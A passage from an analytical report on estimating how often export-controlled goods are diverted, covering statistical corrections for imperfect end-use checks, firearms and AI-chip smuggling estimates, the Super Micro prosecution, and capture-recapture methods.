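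Access is also likely to be worst where diversion matters most. A government that wants American technology for its military has little reason to help US officials find out where it went. Russia stopped cooperating the same year that strict new controls gave its buyers a much stronger reason to smuggle. Officials can still visit distributors in third countries, but if a distributor has sent electronics on to Russia, the officials cannot follow the goods to the factory that uses them.

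The pattern has exceptions. Hong Kong, a major transit point for goods bound for mainland China, gave US officials free access in 2003. In Latin America and Africa, a lack of American staff has been the main obstacle to checking firearms.

Changes in access can also look like changes in compliance. Suppose Chinese buyers divert goods more often than average, and China stops allowing visits. BIS would rate the blocked checks unverified, and its worldwide unfavorable rate would fall even if no buyer changed its behavior.

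## Calculating prevalence from a check rate

The prevalence of diversion in a population of shipments is a weighted average of two rates, one for the shipments that officials check and one for the rest:

P = c·p₁ + (1 − c)·p₀

Here P is the prevalence among all shipments, p₁ is the prevalence among checked shipments, and p₀ is the prevalence among unchecked shipments. Coverage, c, is the share of shipments that officials check. Suppose officials check 100 of 1,000 shipments, and buyers diverted 20 of the checked shipments and 90 of the 900 unchecked shipments. Then c = 0.1, p₁ = 0.2 and p₀ = 0.1, so P = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.11, or 110 shipments in 1,000.

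Shipping records give c, and the checks provide evidence about p₁. The checks provide evidence about p₀ only if we assume something about how unchecked shipments compare with checked ones.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 1,786,369 exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, of which BIS selected 174 for verification. Coverage was 0.000097, or about one in 10,000. Suppose BIS had completed all 174 checks and established with certainty that exactly 35 of the shipments had been diverted. The total diverted could still be anywhere from 35 to 1,786,230, which puts P between 0.002 and 99.99 percent. The true figure is surely nowhere near the top of that range, but we infer that from general knowledge of trade because the checks alone can't establish it.

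Limiting the calculation to a narrower population shrinks the range for P only slightly. Commerce's checks in the early 2000s equaled 5.6 percent of the licenses it approved for countries of concern. Even if officials had learned the truth about every license they checked, the range would have been 94.4 percentage points wide. When p₁ is known exactly, the width is always 1 − c, so officials would have to check 90 percent of shipments to narrow the range to ten points.

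### Correcting for wrong ratings

In practice p₁ is not known exactly either, because officials miss some diversions and rate some undiverted shipments unfavorable. Let a be the observed unfavorable rate, Se the sensitivity of the checks and Sp their specificity. Unfavorable ratings come from diverted shipments that officials recognize, which make up Se·p₁ of all checks, and from undiverted shipments that they rate unfavorable anyway, which make up (1 − Sp)·(1 − p₁). So:

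a = Se·p₁ + (1 − Sp)·(1 − p₁)

Solving for p₁ gives:

p₁ = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

BIS rated 38 of its 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus unfavorable, so a = 5.6 percent. If sensitivity is 50 percent and specificity is 98 percent, then p₁ = (0.056 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.98 − 1), or 7.5 percent, which is 51 diverted shipments. Officials would have rated about half of these unfavorable, and the other 12 or 13 unfavorable ratings would have been false positives.

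Nobody has measured the sensitivity or specificity of end-use checks. The values of 50 and 98 percent are assumptions, and so are all the others in this table, which shows p₁ for the same 676 checks:

| Assumed sensitivity | Specificity 95% | Specificity 98% | Specificity 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7% | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| 70% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 7.5% | 11.2% |
| 30% | 2.5% | 12.9% | 18.7% |
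| 10% | 12.4% | 45.3% | 56.2% |

The prevalence estimate depends heavily on specificity. With sensitivity at 50 percent, raising specificity from 95 to 100 percent makes the estimate eight times as high. When most of the checked goods have not been diverted, a small error rate among those goods produces many unfavorable ratings. At 95 percent specificity, about 33 of the 38 unfavorable ratings would be false positives.

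The data exclude some combinations of sensitivity and specificity. If specificity were below 94.4 percent, false positives alone would produce more than 38 unfavorable ratings, and the formula would give a negative prevalence. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a result below 0 or above 100 percent means the assumed sensitivity and specificity could not have produced the observed rate. The formula also cannot be used when Se = 1 − Sp, because the denominator is zero. Diverters and honest companies are then equally likely to get an unfavorable rating, so the rate provides no information about diversion.

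Even when a test's accuracy has been measured, the prevalence estimate can be very uncertain. Edwards and colleagues apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 225 pregnant participants took a rapid HIV test and 12 of them, or 5.3 percent, tested positive. A separate study had compared the rapid test with a more accurate one and found a sensitivity of 94.1 percent and a specificity of 96.9 percent. Correcting for these values lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that error arises because the comparison study included only 32 people without HIV, too few to estimate the specificity precisely. No such comparison study exists for end-use checks.

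### Unverified checks

The calculation for the Russia-related checks counted the 94 unverified ones as "not unfavorable". The assumed sensitivity therefore had to allow for diverters whose checks were unverified, such as a distributor who disappeared before the visit. It is often clearer to treat these checks as missing results and calculate how much they could change the prevalence estimate.

The economist Charles Manski developed a general way to do this, beginning in 1989. The method is to fill in every missing result with the lowest possible value, then with the highest. For the Russia-related checks, this gives the earlier range of 5.6 to 19.5 percent, which applies to p₁ if every completed check was right and every unfavorable rating meant diversion. These limits are called worst-case bounds because they hold whatever the reason for the missing results, even if diverters avoid visits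 far more often than honest companies do.

The bounds shift or widen if completed checks can be wrong. BIS reached a favorable or unfavorable rating in 582 checks, and 6.5 percent of those were unfavorable. If these checks had a sensitivity of 50 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence of 9.4 percent, or 55 shipments. About 27 of the 544 favorable ratings would then be wrong. Adding none or all of the unverified checks to those 55 gives bounds of 8.1 and 22.0 percent of all checks.

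If we assume only that sensitivity is between 30 and 90 percent and specificity is between 95 and 100 percent, the bounds on prevalence are 1.5 and 32.6 percent. The lower bound is now below the published rate of 5.6 percent because many unfavorable ratings could be false positives.

Some researchers prefer to estimate missing results from the results of similar people. In the HIV survey, 19 of the 244 pregnant participants refused the test. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested participants who resembled them in age, education, drinking and whether they exchanged sex for cash. This raised the share testing positive only from 5.3 to 5.4 percent, whereas the worst-case bounds would have been 4.9 and 12.7 percent.

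To produce a single number, the weighting assumes that people who refused were no more likely to have HIV than similar people who accepted. The same assumption is hard to believe for companies that BIS could not verify.

### The parallel with early COVID-19 testing

Epidemiologists faced much the same problem in the spring of 2020. Few people had been tested for COVID-19, most of those tested had symptoms or known contact with an infected person, and the tests missed some infections. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) worked out what the test results could establish about the share of people who had ever been infected.

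By April 6, 2020, about 0.5 percent of the population of Illinois had taken a test. Without any assumption about the untested, the infection rate could have been almost anything from 0 to 100 percent. The range was almost as wide in New York, where 1.7 percent had taken a test. Manski and Molinari then assumed that infection was at least as common among tested people as among untested people, which is plausible when doctors test people because they are coughing. Under that assumption, the infection rate in the whole population can't be higher than the rate among the tested.

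But the ceiling can be higher than the share of tests that came back positive, because some negative results may be wrong. In Illinois, 19.5 percent of tests were positive, by coincidence the same as BIS's combined rate of unfavorable and unverified checks. Manski and Molinari allowed for 10 to 40 percent of negative results being wrong. If 40 percent were wrong, the infection rate among tested people was 19.5 percent plus 40 percent of the other 80.5 percent, or 51.7 percent. That was the upper end of their range for Illinois. The lower end was 0.1 percent, which assumes that nobody outside the tested group was infected.

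End-use checks are harder to interpret than COVID-19 tests in one respect, because State and BIS also issue unfavorable ratings for reasons other than diversion. The number of unfavorable ratings is therefore not a firm minimum for the number of diversions. Positive COVID-19 tests did provide such a minimum for infections, because they were almost always right.

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, agreed with the general approach but objected to assuming a range for the share of negative results that were wrong. Assuming that at least 10 percent are wrong implies that some tested people are infected even if every test comes back negative. If up to 40 percent may be wrong, the ceiling on prevalence can never fall below 40 percent, whatever the data. Stoye instead assumed that the tests detected between 70 and 95 percent of infections,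 a range supported by medical studies. For Illinois on March 16, this lowered the ceiling from 45.5 to 13.1 percent.

The same problem arises with end-use checks. Assuming that between 10 and 40 percent of BIS's 544 favorable ratings are wrong adds between 54 and 218 undetected diversions to the estimate before any unfavorable rating is counted, even though the range may seem cautious. It also implies that officials recognized at most 41 percent of the diversions they checked. An analyst who believes that should say so and defend it. Stoye's approach of starting from sensitivity makes this easier, although there are no medical studies to supply the range for end-use checks.

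### What each assumption adds

To extrapolate from the Russia-related checks to all similar shipments, we need to know how many shipments the specialists were choosing from, a figure the inspector general's audit does not include. Suppose there were 50,000 shipments of sensitive goods to countries from which such goods often reach Russia, and that all 676 checks concerned these shipments. The checks would then have covered 1.35 percent of them.

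The most useful assumption is that checked shipments were at least as likely to be diverted as unchecked ones, or p₀ ≤ p₁. The weighted average P then cannot exceed p₁. The upper limit on prevalence is therefore p₁, which corrects for missed diversions, and not the published unfavorable rate a, as is commonly thought. For example, if sensitivity is 50 percent, specificity is 98 percent and targeting does no better than chance, a true prevalence of 7.5 percent produces a published rate of 5.6 percent.

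Assuming that targeting works well lowers the ceiling further. Stoye measures the strength of targeting with a number, κ (the Greek letter kappa). It is the odds that officials check a diverted shipment, divided by the odds that they check an undiverted one. When checks are rare, κ = 5 means that a diverted shipment is about five times as likely to receive a check. Once p₁ has been corrected for wrong ratings, Stoye's formula for the prevalence becomes:

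P = p₁ · [1 + (κ − 1)·c·(1 − p₁)] / [κ·(1 − p₁) + p₁]

With low coverage, this amounts to dividing the odds of diversion among the checked shipments by κ. If p₁ is 20 percent, those odds are 1 to 4. If κ is 5, the odds for the whole population are 1 to 20, so P is a little under 5 percent.

The next table applies these assumptions to the hypothetical 50,000 shipments. Each row adds an assumption to those in the rows above or makes one of them stricter.

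| Assumption added | Lowest P | Highest P |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Sensitivity is 30–90% and specificity 95–100% in completed checks | 0.02% | 99% |
| Checked shipments are at least as likely to have been diverted (κ ≥ 1) | 0.02% | 33% |
| Diverted shipments are at least twice as likely to be checked (κ ≥ 2) | 0.02% | 20% |
| They are at most 20 times as likely to be checked (κ ≤ 20) | 0.1% | 20% |
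| Unverified shipments were diverted as often as the others checked | 0.1% | 12% |
| Sensitivity is exactly 50% and specificity exactly 98% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

Knowing more about the accuracy of the checks barely narrows the range of possible prevalence by itself, because 98.65 percent of the shipments were never checked. The assumption about targeting accounts for most of the narrowing, from 99 to 33 percent. Once that assumption is made, better information about accuracy becomes valuable, because p₁ then also limits the prevalence among the unchecked shipments.

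Assuming a limit on how well officials target their checks raises the lowest possible prevalence. The figure of 0.02 percent requires officials to have found and checked every diverted shipment among the 50,000, which specialists who search spreadsheets by hand are unlikely to have managed. If diverted shipments are at most 20 times as likely to be checked as other shipments, officials must have left some diverted shipments unchecked. Stoye shows the same effect for Italy in April 2020, where assuming κ ≤ 10 raised the minimum infection rate from 0.3 to 3.3 percent.

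The later rows give narrower ranges but rely on assumptions that are harder to believe. The range in the last row, 0.6 to 5.0 percent, is precise enough to be useful, but it depends on exact values for sensitivity and specificity that nobody has measured. Someone who rejects those values but accepts the first three assumptions can conclude only that the prevalence is at most 20 percent.

Even the assumption that κ is at least 1 can fail, for example if smugglers make their shipments look more ordinary than legitimate ones. If diverted shipments were half as likely to be checked as others, the ceiling in the third row would rise from 33 to 49 percent.

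Better data can sometimes replace an assumption about targeting. In *What can we learn about SARS-CoV-2 prevalence from testing and hospital data?*, Sacks, Menachemi and colleagues (2022) placed tight bounds on Indiana's infection rate using test results from hospital patients, who were tested at very high rates even when they had come in for something other than COVID-19. The equivalent in export control would be a group of shipments that officials almost always check, for a reason unrelated to suspicion. A license condition that required a visit after every delivery could create such a group, although extending the results to shipments without that condition would still require an argument.

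### Modeling violation and detection together

Economists have tried to estimate sensitivity from inspection results instead of assuming a value for it. Feinstein developed a method for this in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) and applied a version of it to US tax audits in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991).

The method uses two equations. One relates the chance and amount of evasion to the taxpayer's characteristics, such as income and business ownership. The other relates the share of evasion the tax examiner finds to the examiner's characteristics and the complexity of the return. An audit that finds nothing can mean either that there was no evasion or that the examiner missed it, and the model allows for both. The estimates are the combination of evasion and detection rates that best fits the whole set of audits.

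The information about how often examiners detect evasion comes largely from differences between them. If two examiners audit similar taxpayers, and one finds evasion in 80 percent of returns and the other in 40 percent, the second is probably missing a lot of it. Feinstein had 2,267 audits from 1982 and 3,050 from 1985. In each year, 43 examiners handled at least 15 audits. The share of returns on which they found evasion ranged from 25 percent to more than 90 percent.

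Feinstein estimated that examiners found about half of the income that taxpayers had failed to report. The resulting estimate of unpaid tax for 1987 was $83.7 billion, close to the tax agency's figure of $84.9 billion. The agency had based its figure partly on a study in which a second set of examiners went over the same returns with records that the first set did not have. Because the two methods were so different, their agreement is good evidence that the estimates were roughly right.

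Feinstein's model estimated a somewhat lower detection rate for overstated deductions than for hidden income, even though deductions should be easier for examiners to catch because they leave a paper trail. Feinstein took this as a reason to treat the absolute detection rates with caution.

If p is the share of cases with a violation and q is the share of violations that inspectors detect, then inspectors find violations in p·q of all cases. Inspection results mainly measure this product, which makes it hard to estimate p and q separately. A rate of 6 percent could mean that 6 percent of shipments were diverted and officials caught them all, or that 60 percent were diverted and officials caught one in ten. Feinstein gives an example in which no amount of such data can separate p from q. Models with other mathematical forms can separate them, but the answer then depends partly on having chosen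 the right form.

Detection-controlled estimation would be harder to apply to end-use checks than to tax audits. It requires a record of every check, including the goods, the country, the age of the shipment, the officer, whether the officer saw the item, and the result. It also requires many checks per officer and a reasonable number of violations. Examiners in Feinstein's sample found underreported income on about two-thirds of returns, after weighting. BIS had 38 unfavorable results in the Russia-related group. According to its reply to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst posted abroad at the time, so there were about three unfavorable results per person.

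Each officer covers a particular region, so if the officer in Dubai reports more violations than the one in Helsinki, we can't tell whether the Dubai officer is more observant or the companies there divert more goods. More data of the same kind would not separate these explanations. BIS would have to rotate officers between regions, or send two officers to check the same companies independently.

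The model would also have to allow for false positives, which Feinstein's does not, and to account for how specialists chose the shipments. The tax agency deliberately audited more business owners and farmers than a random sample would contain, but it knew by how much and could correct for this with weights. Business owners made up 32 percent of the 1982 sample before weighting and 11 percent after. BIS could not calculate such weights for past checks, because the specialists kept no records of how they chose.

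Feinstein suggests the more practical step of giving outstanding examiners a set of reference cases and using their results to calibrate everyone else's. BIS could similarly repeat some checks already rated favorable, sending experienced officers with the full shipping records, intelligence reports and a technical specialist. If they found diversions that the first officer could have seen, BIS would have its first direct evidence on sensitivity. The second team would also miss some diversions, so the result would be an upper limit on sensitivity unless its errors could be estimated too.

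### Three common inferences that fail

The State Department rated 27 percent of its Blue Lantern cases in fiscal 2025 unfavorable. Concluding that 27 percent of US arms exports are diverted would require assuming that the checked cases are typical of all exports and that every unfavorable rating means a diversion, even in a pre-license check.

Even if all the cases had been post-shipment checks, an unfavorable rate of 27 percent could reflect very different amounts of diversion. With sensitivity at 50 percent, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence among checked cases of 8 percent if specificity is 75 percent, and 43 percent if specificity is 90 percent. The rough specificity of 68 percent calculated earlier from five other years of Blue Lantern results gives an impossible prevalence of minus 28 percent. Either State gave unfavorable ratings to a smaller share of honest companies in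 2025 than in those years, or the rough figure was wrong. In both cases, a specificity estimate from one period may not hold in another.

Targeting pushes the published rate above the true prevalence, but missed diversions push it below. People who notice the targeting often overlook the missed diversions and mistakenly conclude that the true rate must be lower than the published one. Which effect is larger depends on κ and on sensitivity. Suppose the published rate is 5.6 percent and there are no false positives. If officials recognize half of the diversions they check, the true prevalence is lower than the published rate only if a diverted shipment is more than about 2.1 times as likely to be checked as an undiverted one. If they recognize 30 percent, it must be more than about 3.9 times as likely, and if they recognize 10 percent, more than 21 times. False positives lower these thresholds.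 For exports of all kinds, targeting is easily strong enough to exceed them. Nobody knows whether it is for sensitive electronics going to transit countries.

The third mistake is to read a falling rate as a sign of less diversion. Blue Lantern's unfavorable rate fell from 36 percent in fiscal 2024 to 27 percent in fiscal 2025. Suppose that in the first year 10 percent of the checked shipments were diverted, and officials rated 60 percent of the diverted shipments and a third of the honest ones unfavorable. The unfavorable rate would be 36 percent. Now suppose that in the second year diversion doubled to 20 percent, and officials still rated 60 percent of the diverted shipments unfavorable but only 19 percent of the honest ones, perhaps because more companies answered their letters. The unfavorable rate would fall to 27 percent.

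A count of detected violations is no easier to interpret, because inspections can also change behavior. Buechel and Muehlheusser point out in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* that very different levels of monitoring and misbehavior can look the same to outsiders who see only the number of detections. Suppose 100 shipments have been diverted and officials check a tenth of all shipments at random. They will find about ten of the diverted ones. If they checked half of all shipments, and the greater risk of getting caught reduced the number diverted to 20, they would still find about ten, even though diversion had fallen by 80 percent.

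## Other evidence of diversion

People also discover diversion without end-use checks. Police recover guns, journalists find banned chips on sale in China, and Ukrainian soldiers collect the wreckage of Russian missiles. This evidence is difficult to compare with the results of the checks because each source reveals only certain kinds of diversion, and none directly measures the share of exports that buyers divert.

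### Firearms

Commerce rated 92 percent of its firearms checks favorable in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. In October 2023, just after that period ended, it stopped issuing new licenses for many firearms exports to nongovernment buyers. According to GAO, Commerce had identified "several instances" of diversion or misuse of lawfully exported guns. In one, a gun licensed for Peru was later used to kill an Ecuadorian presidential candidate. In others, commercial resellers in third countries had passed guns on to Russia.

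These cases are consistent with the 92 percent. Commerce's checks equaled 1.6 percent of the license applications it decided, so if officials had chosen at random, they would have checked about one in sixty of the licenses behind the diverted guns. Even a check might have missed the diversion. If officials had visited the Peruvian buyer soon after delivery, they might have found the gun where it was supposed to be.

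During the pause, the State Department drew up the list of 36 countries where the risk of diversion or misuse was especially high, using factors such as arms trafficking, corruption, organized crime and political violence. In 2024, Commerce made denial the default for applications to export guns to nongovernment buyers in those countries, and it revoked existing licenses for such exports. It also cut the normal life of a firearms license from four years to one.

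GAO found that US exports of nonautomatic and semiautomatic firearms to the 36 countries grew from $63 million in fiscal years 2017–2019 to $101 million in fiscal years 2021–2023, after adjusting for inflation. Exports to Peru rose from about $1.8 million to $4.6 million. More guns were therefore going to places where diversion was a serious risk, but these figures do not measure how many buyers diverted guns.

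Commerce reversed its policy in September 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that the 2024 rule had "prohibited" firearms exports to 36 countries with no benefit to national security. "Prohibited" overstates the rule, which did not apply to government buyers and let exporters to other buyers try to show that a particular sale was safe. BIS gave no estimate of diversion to support the repeal, and the "several instances" cited earlier do not provide one.

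Tracing recovered guns would provide better evidence. If police abroad sent US officials the serial numbers of the US guns they recovered, the officials could look for them in the records of licensed exports. Suppose they traced 200 of 1,000 recovered guns to licensed exports. Then 20 percent of the recovered guns had left the United States lawfully, but the share of lawful exports that buyers diverted could be very different. If exporters had shipped 100,000 guns under license, the 200 would be 0.2 percent of them, and some of the 200 might still have belonged to the licensed buyer when police seized them.

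The true share could be much higher than 0.2 percent, because police recover only some diverted guns and do not trace all of those. They have more reason to trace a gun that killed a presidential candidate than one used in an ordinary robbery. Police may never recover guns that reach the Russian army.

### How many AI chips reached China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

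They considered two ways smuggling might work and broke each into factors, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each sold per year. They took plausible values for these factors from press reports, calculated a total for each way, and combined the totals, weighting each by how likely they thought that way was.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers containing restricted chips and 75 for individual chips. Sellers who stated their stock had about 1,200 chips on average in the server listings and 400 in the individual-chip listings. Multiplying the number of listings of each type by its average gives a total of about 98,000 chips. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake and large deals are unlikely to appear on a public website. Several sellers may also have been advertising the same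 stock.

A newer estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, covers smuggling through the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways and measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

The first starts with public allegations about missing or diverted chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then raises it to allow for smuggling that nobody has reported. The median result is 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Its median is 700,000. Averaging the two, with more weight on the first, gives a combined median of 660,000. (The combined median is closer to the higher figure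 because both distributions have long upper tails.)

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, also made an estimate, which Epoch AI compares with its own:

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

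The estimates are fairly consistent, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI used their ranges for the number of sellers and the volume per seller. If those ranges are wrong, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI's first method depends heavily on the share of chip smuggling that becomes public, which nobody has measured. Epoch assumes a median of 25 percent, based partly on evidence about how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are discovered. Its 90 percent range is 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. If chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s reached China in the known cases, the total smuggled would be 600,000 at a 25 percent share, 1.5 million at 10 percent, and under 190,000 at 80 percent.

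Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of China's. Its range for smuggled computing power corresponds to roughly 1 to 7 percent of the world total. The share of exported chips that smugglers diverted must be higher, because the world total includes chips that never left the United States.

### The Super Micro case

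Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. One concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, an American company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud provider. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

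Prosecutors brought the Super Micro case in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say most of these servers went to China, but the indictment gives a minimum value only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when the defendants allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth. Headlines about a $2.5 billion diversion therefore go beyond the specific allegation. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants tried to deceive inspectors from Super Micro and the Commerce Department.

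Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, and a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. In August, his trial was scheduled for March 2027.

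On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that Shao allegedly used his companies to hide orders placed for Megaspeed and customers in China. The department said one of those companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao and Chang are fugitives.

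Super Micro is not a defendant. The company wrote in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. Its chief executive wrote in *A Letter From CEO Charles Liang* (2026) that the company appeared to be a victim. An investigation led by its board later found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the alleged scheme. Nvidia, whose chips were in the servers, had said in response to earlier smuggling reports that it insists that its customers and partners follow the export rules.

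*Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) describes an earlier internal investigation, in which a Super Micro board member reviewed 11 export transactions in 2024. He or she found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get around export controls or knew of any diversion, although the alleged scheme was already under way. The review may have been accurate about those 11 transactions, but such a small sample showed little about the rest.

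In its annual report, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims that export controls kept sensitive items from parties of concern in fiscal 2025. In the same report, it calls the Super Micro prosecution the "largest semiconductor smuggling case ever." Prosecutors in that case allege a $510 million diversion in fiscal 2025, and if they are right, BIS's claim is false. We can't compare the allegations with an unfavorable rate for AI chips, because BIS has not published one.

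Even a published rate might not have shown how many chips were diverted, because it counts every check equally and a few buyers may account for most of the diversion. Suppose 99 foreign companies each buy 1,000 chips and keep them, while one company buys 99,000 and resells them all. If officials check every company once and make no mistakes, 1 percent of the checks will be unfavorable, although half of the chips have been diverted.

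Prosecutions also reveal diversion slowly and selectively. Epoch AI notes a long gap between when BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer and when the charges became public. Prosecutors need evidence against someone they can name, so a large scheme that leaves years of messages and invoices is probably more likely to end in an indictment than a traveler with a few chips in a suitcase.

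Grunewald and Fist propose measuring chip smuggling more directly by having chip designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. If BIS required regular proof as a condition of export, it would have data on far more chips than officials could visit. A missing response would still be ambiguous, since the chip could be in China, broken or switched off.

### American parts in Russian weapons

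Independent researchers have uncovered large-scale smuggling of chips to Russia by examining military equipment that Ukrainian soldiers collected. They can open a missile or drone, identify the makers of its components from their markings, and use any serial numbers or date codes to investigate where the parts came from. A genuine American part inside a Russian missile is excellent evidence that the part reached Russia's military, even if officials gave the distributor that bought it a favorable rating.

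However, the part may not be evidence of diversion. It could have reached Russia legally before the strict controls of February 2022, or come from an American company's factory in Asia without ever being a US export. A date code later than the controls rules out the first explanation but not the second. US rules can also cover some foreign-made goods, so the label may not be enough to tell whether anyone broke the law.

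A count of recovered parts is an even worse measure of the diversion rate. Suppose researchers find 500 copies of a cheap American chip that its maker sells by the tens of millions. Russia may have imported 5,000 of them or 500,000. The number recovered depends on how many weapons Russia fired, how many landed in good enough condition and in places where someone could examine them, and how many the researchers opened. Some studies may count types of component instead of individual parts, in which case 500 copies of one chip add only one to the total.

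Customs records give a better idea of volume. According to a Nikkei Asia analysis cited by Grunewald and Fist, more than $570 million worth of US chips went from China to Russia in 2022, up from $51 million in 2021. The 2022 figure includes some trade from before the new controls, and customs records miss goods that smugglers declared as something else. Still, better record-keeping is unlikely to explain an elevenfold increase.

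The customs data also make it more likely that increased smuggling, and not just better targeting, helped raise the unfavorable share of BIS's Russia-related checks from about 1 percent in fiscal 2022 to 7 percent in fiscal 2023. We can't use these data to judge whether 7 percent was close to the true share, because we don't know how many US chips went to distributors who could have resold them to Russia.

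Grunewald and Fist point out that nobody in China has both the opportunity and the incentive to collect hardware containing smuggled chips and publish what is inside, as Ukrainian soldiers do. The scarcer physical evidence from China is therefore not a sign that fewer chips are smuggled there.

### Estimating the total from two lists

If two organizations each have an incomplete list of diversions, the overlap between the lists can help estimate how many diversions neither has found. This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count fish. They catch, mark and release some fish, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

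Suppose officials making end-use checks have found 60 diverted shipments, and customs investigators have found 40. Twelve are on both lists, so customs found 12 of the 60 that the officials found, or 20 percent. If customs also found 20 percent of all other diverted shipments, its 40 cases are a fifth of the total, which must be 200. In general, the estimate is:

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

N is the total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of cases on both. Together, the two organizations have identified 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different shipments, so the estimate implies that another 112 remain undetected.

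The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a shipment on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other. Government agencies often break this assumption by cooperating. Suppose the officials tell customs about 24 more of their cases, and customs confirms them all. The customs list grows to 64 and the overlap to 36, so the estimate falls to 60 × 64 / 36, or about 107. The agencies still know about only 88 of the 200 diverted shipments, but they now appear to have found most of them.

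Agencies can also make the estimate too high by avoiding duplicate work. If customs drops nine of its original cases because the officials already have them, its list shrinks to 31 and the overlap to three. The estimate rises to 620, even though the 88 known shipments are the same.

Lists can be dependent even if the agencies never speak to each other. Suppose 100 diversions are careless and 100 are careful. Each agency independently finds half of the careless ones and none of the careful ones, so each list has 50 cases, and about 25 cases are on both. Capture–recapture then gives an estimate of about 100, which covers the careless diversions but misses all the careful ones. Since most ways of detecting smuggling work best on careless smugglers, capture–recapture will often give too low a total.

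The Commerce Department inspector general's 2020 audit allows a rough version of this calculation. The auditors searched export records for possible violations and flagged some exports to BIS. BIS considered 13 of them worth pursuing and already knew about seven of those. If the auditors' searches were independent of BIS's own work, BIS had found about 54 percent of violations of this kind. With only 13 cases, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 25 to 81 percent.

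That is probably too optimistic for diversion in general. The auditors could flag only violations that left a trace in US export records, and BIS can find those most easily. A distributor that receives a shipment legally and resells it a month later leaves no such trace. BIS itself also decided which flagged exports deserved a lead.

Capture–recapture would be harder to use for AI chips because it requires knowing which cases are the same. Epoch AI could not tell how many of the chips the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 were also part of the alleged Super Micro scheme. It listed the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases separately, partly because Megaspeed seemed to have different suppliers. Prosecutors now allege that some of the defendants' orders were for Megaspeed, so those two cases may also overlap. Any chips that belong to both would be counted twice in the total of known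 allegations. Treating them as separate in a capture–recapture calculation would understate the overlap and so overstate the amount of unseen smuggling.

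## Adding random checks to targeted ones

Officials could estimate how common diversion is much more directly if they chose some of their checks at random. A random check is less likely than a targeted one to catch a smuggler, but random checks together represent all the shipments that could have been chosen, unlike targeted ones.

Officials would first need a list of the shipments the estimate should cover, such as last year's exports of certain electronics to certain transit countries. Each shipment must have a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chances can differ. Officials would also need to re-check a random sample of the favorable results to estimate how many diversions the first visits missed. For every check, they would need to record whether anyone had diverted the goods, not only whether the company deserved an unfavorable rating.

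### How many random checks it takes

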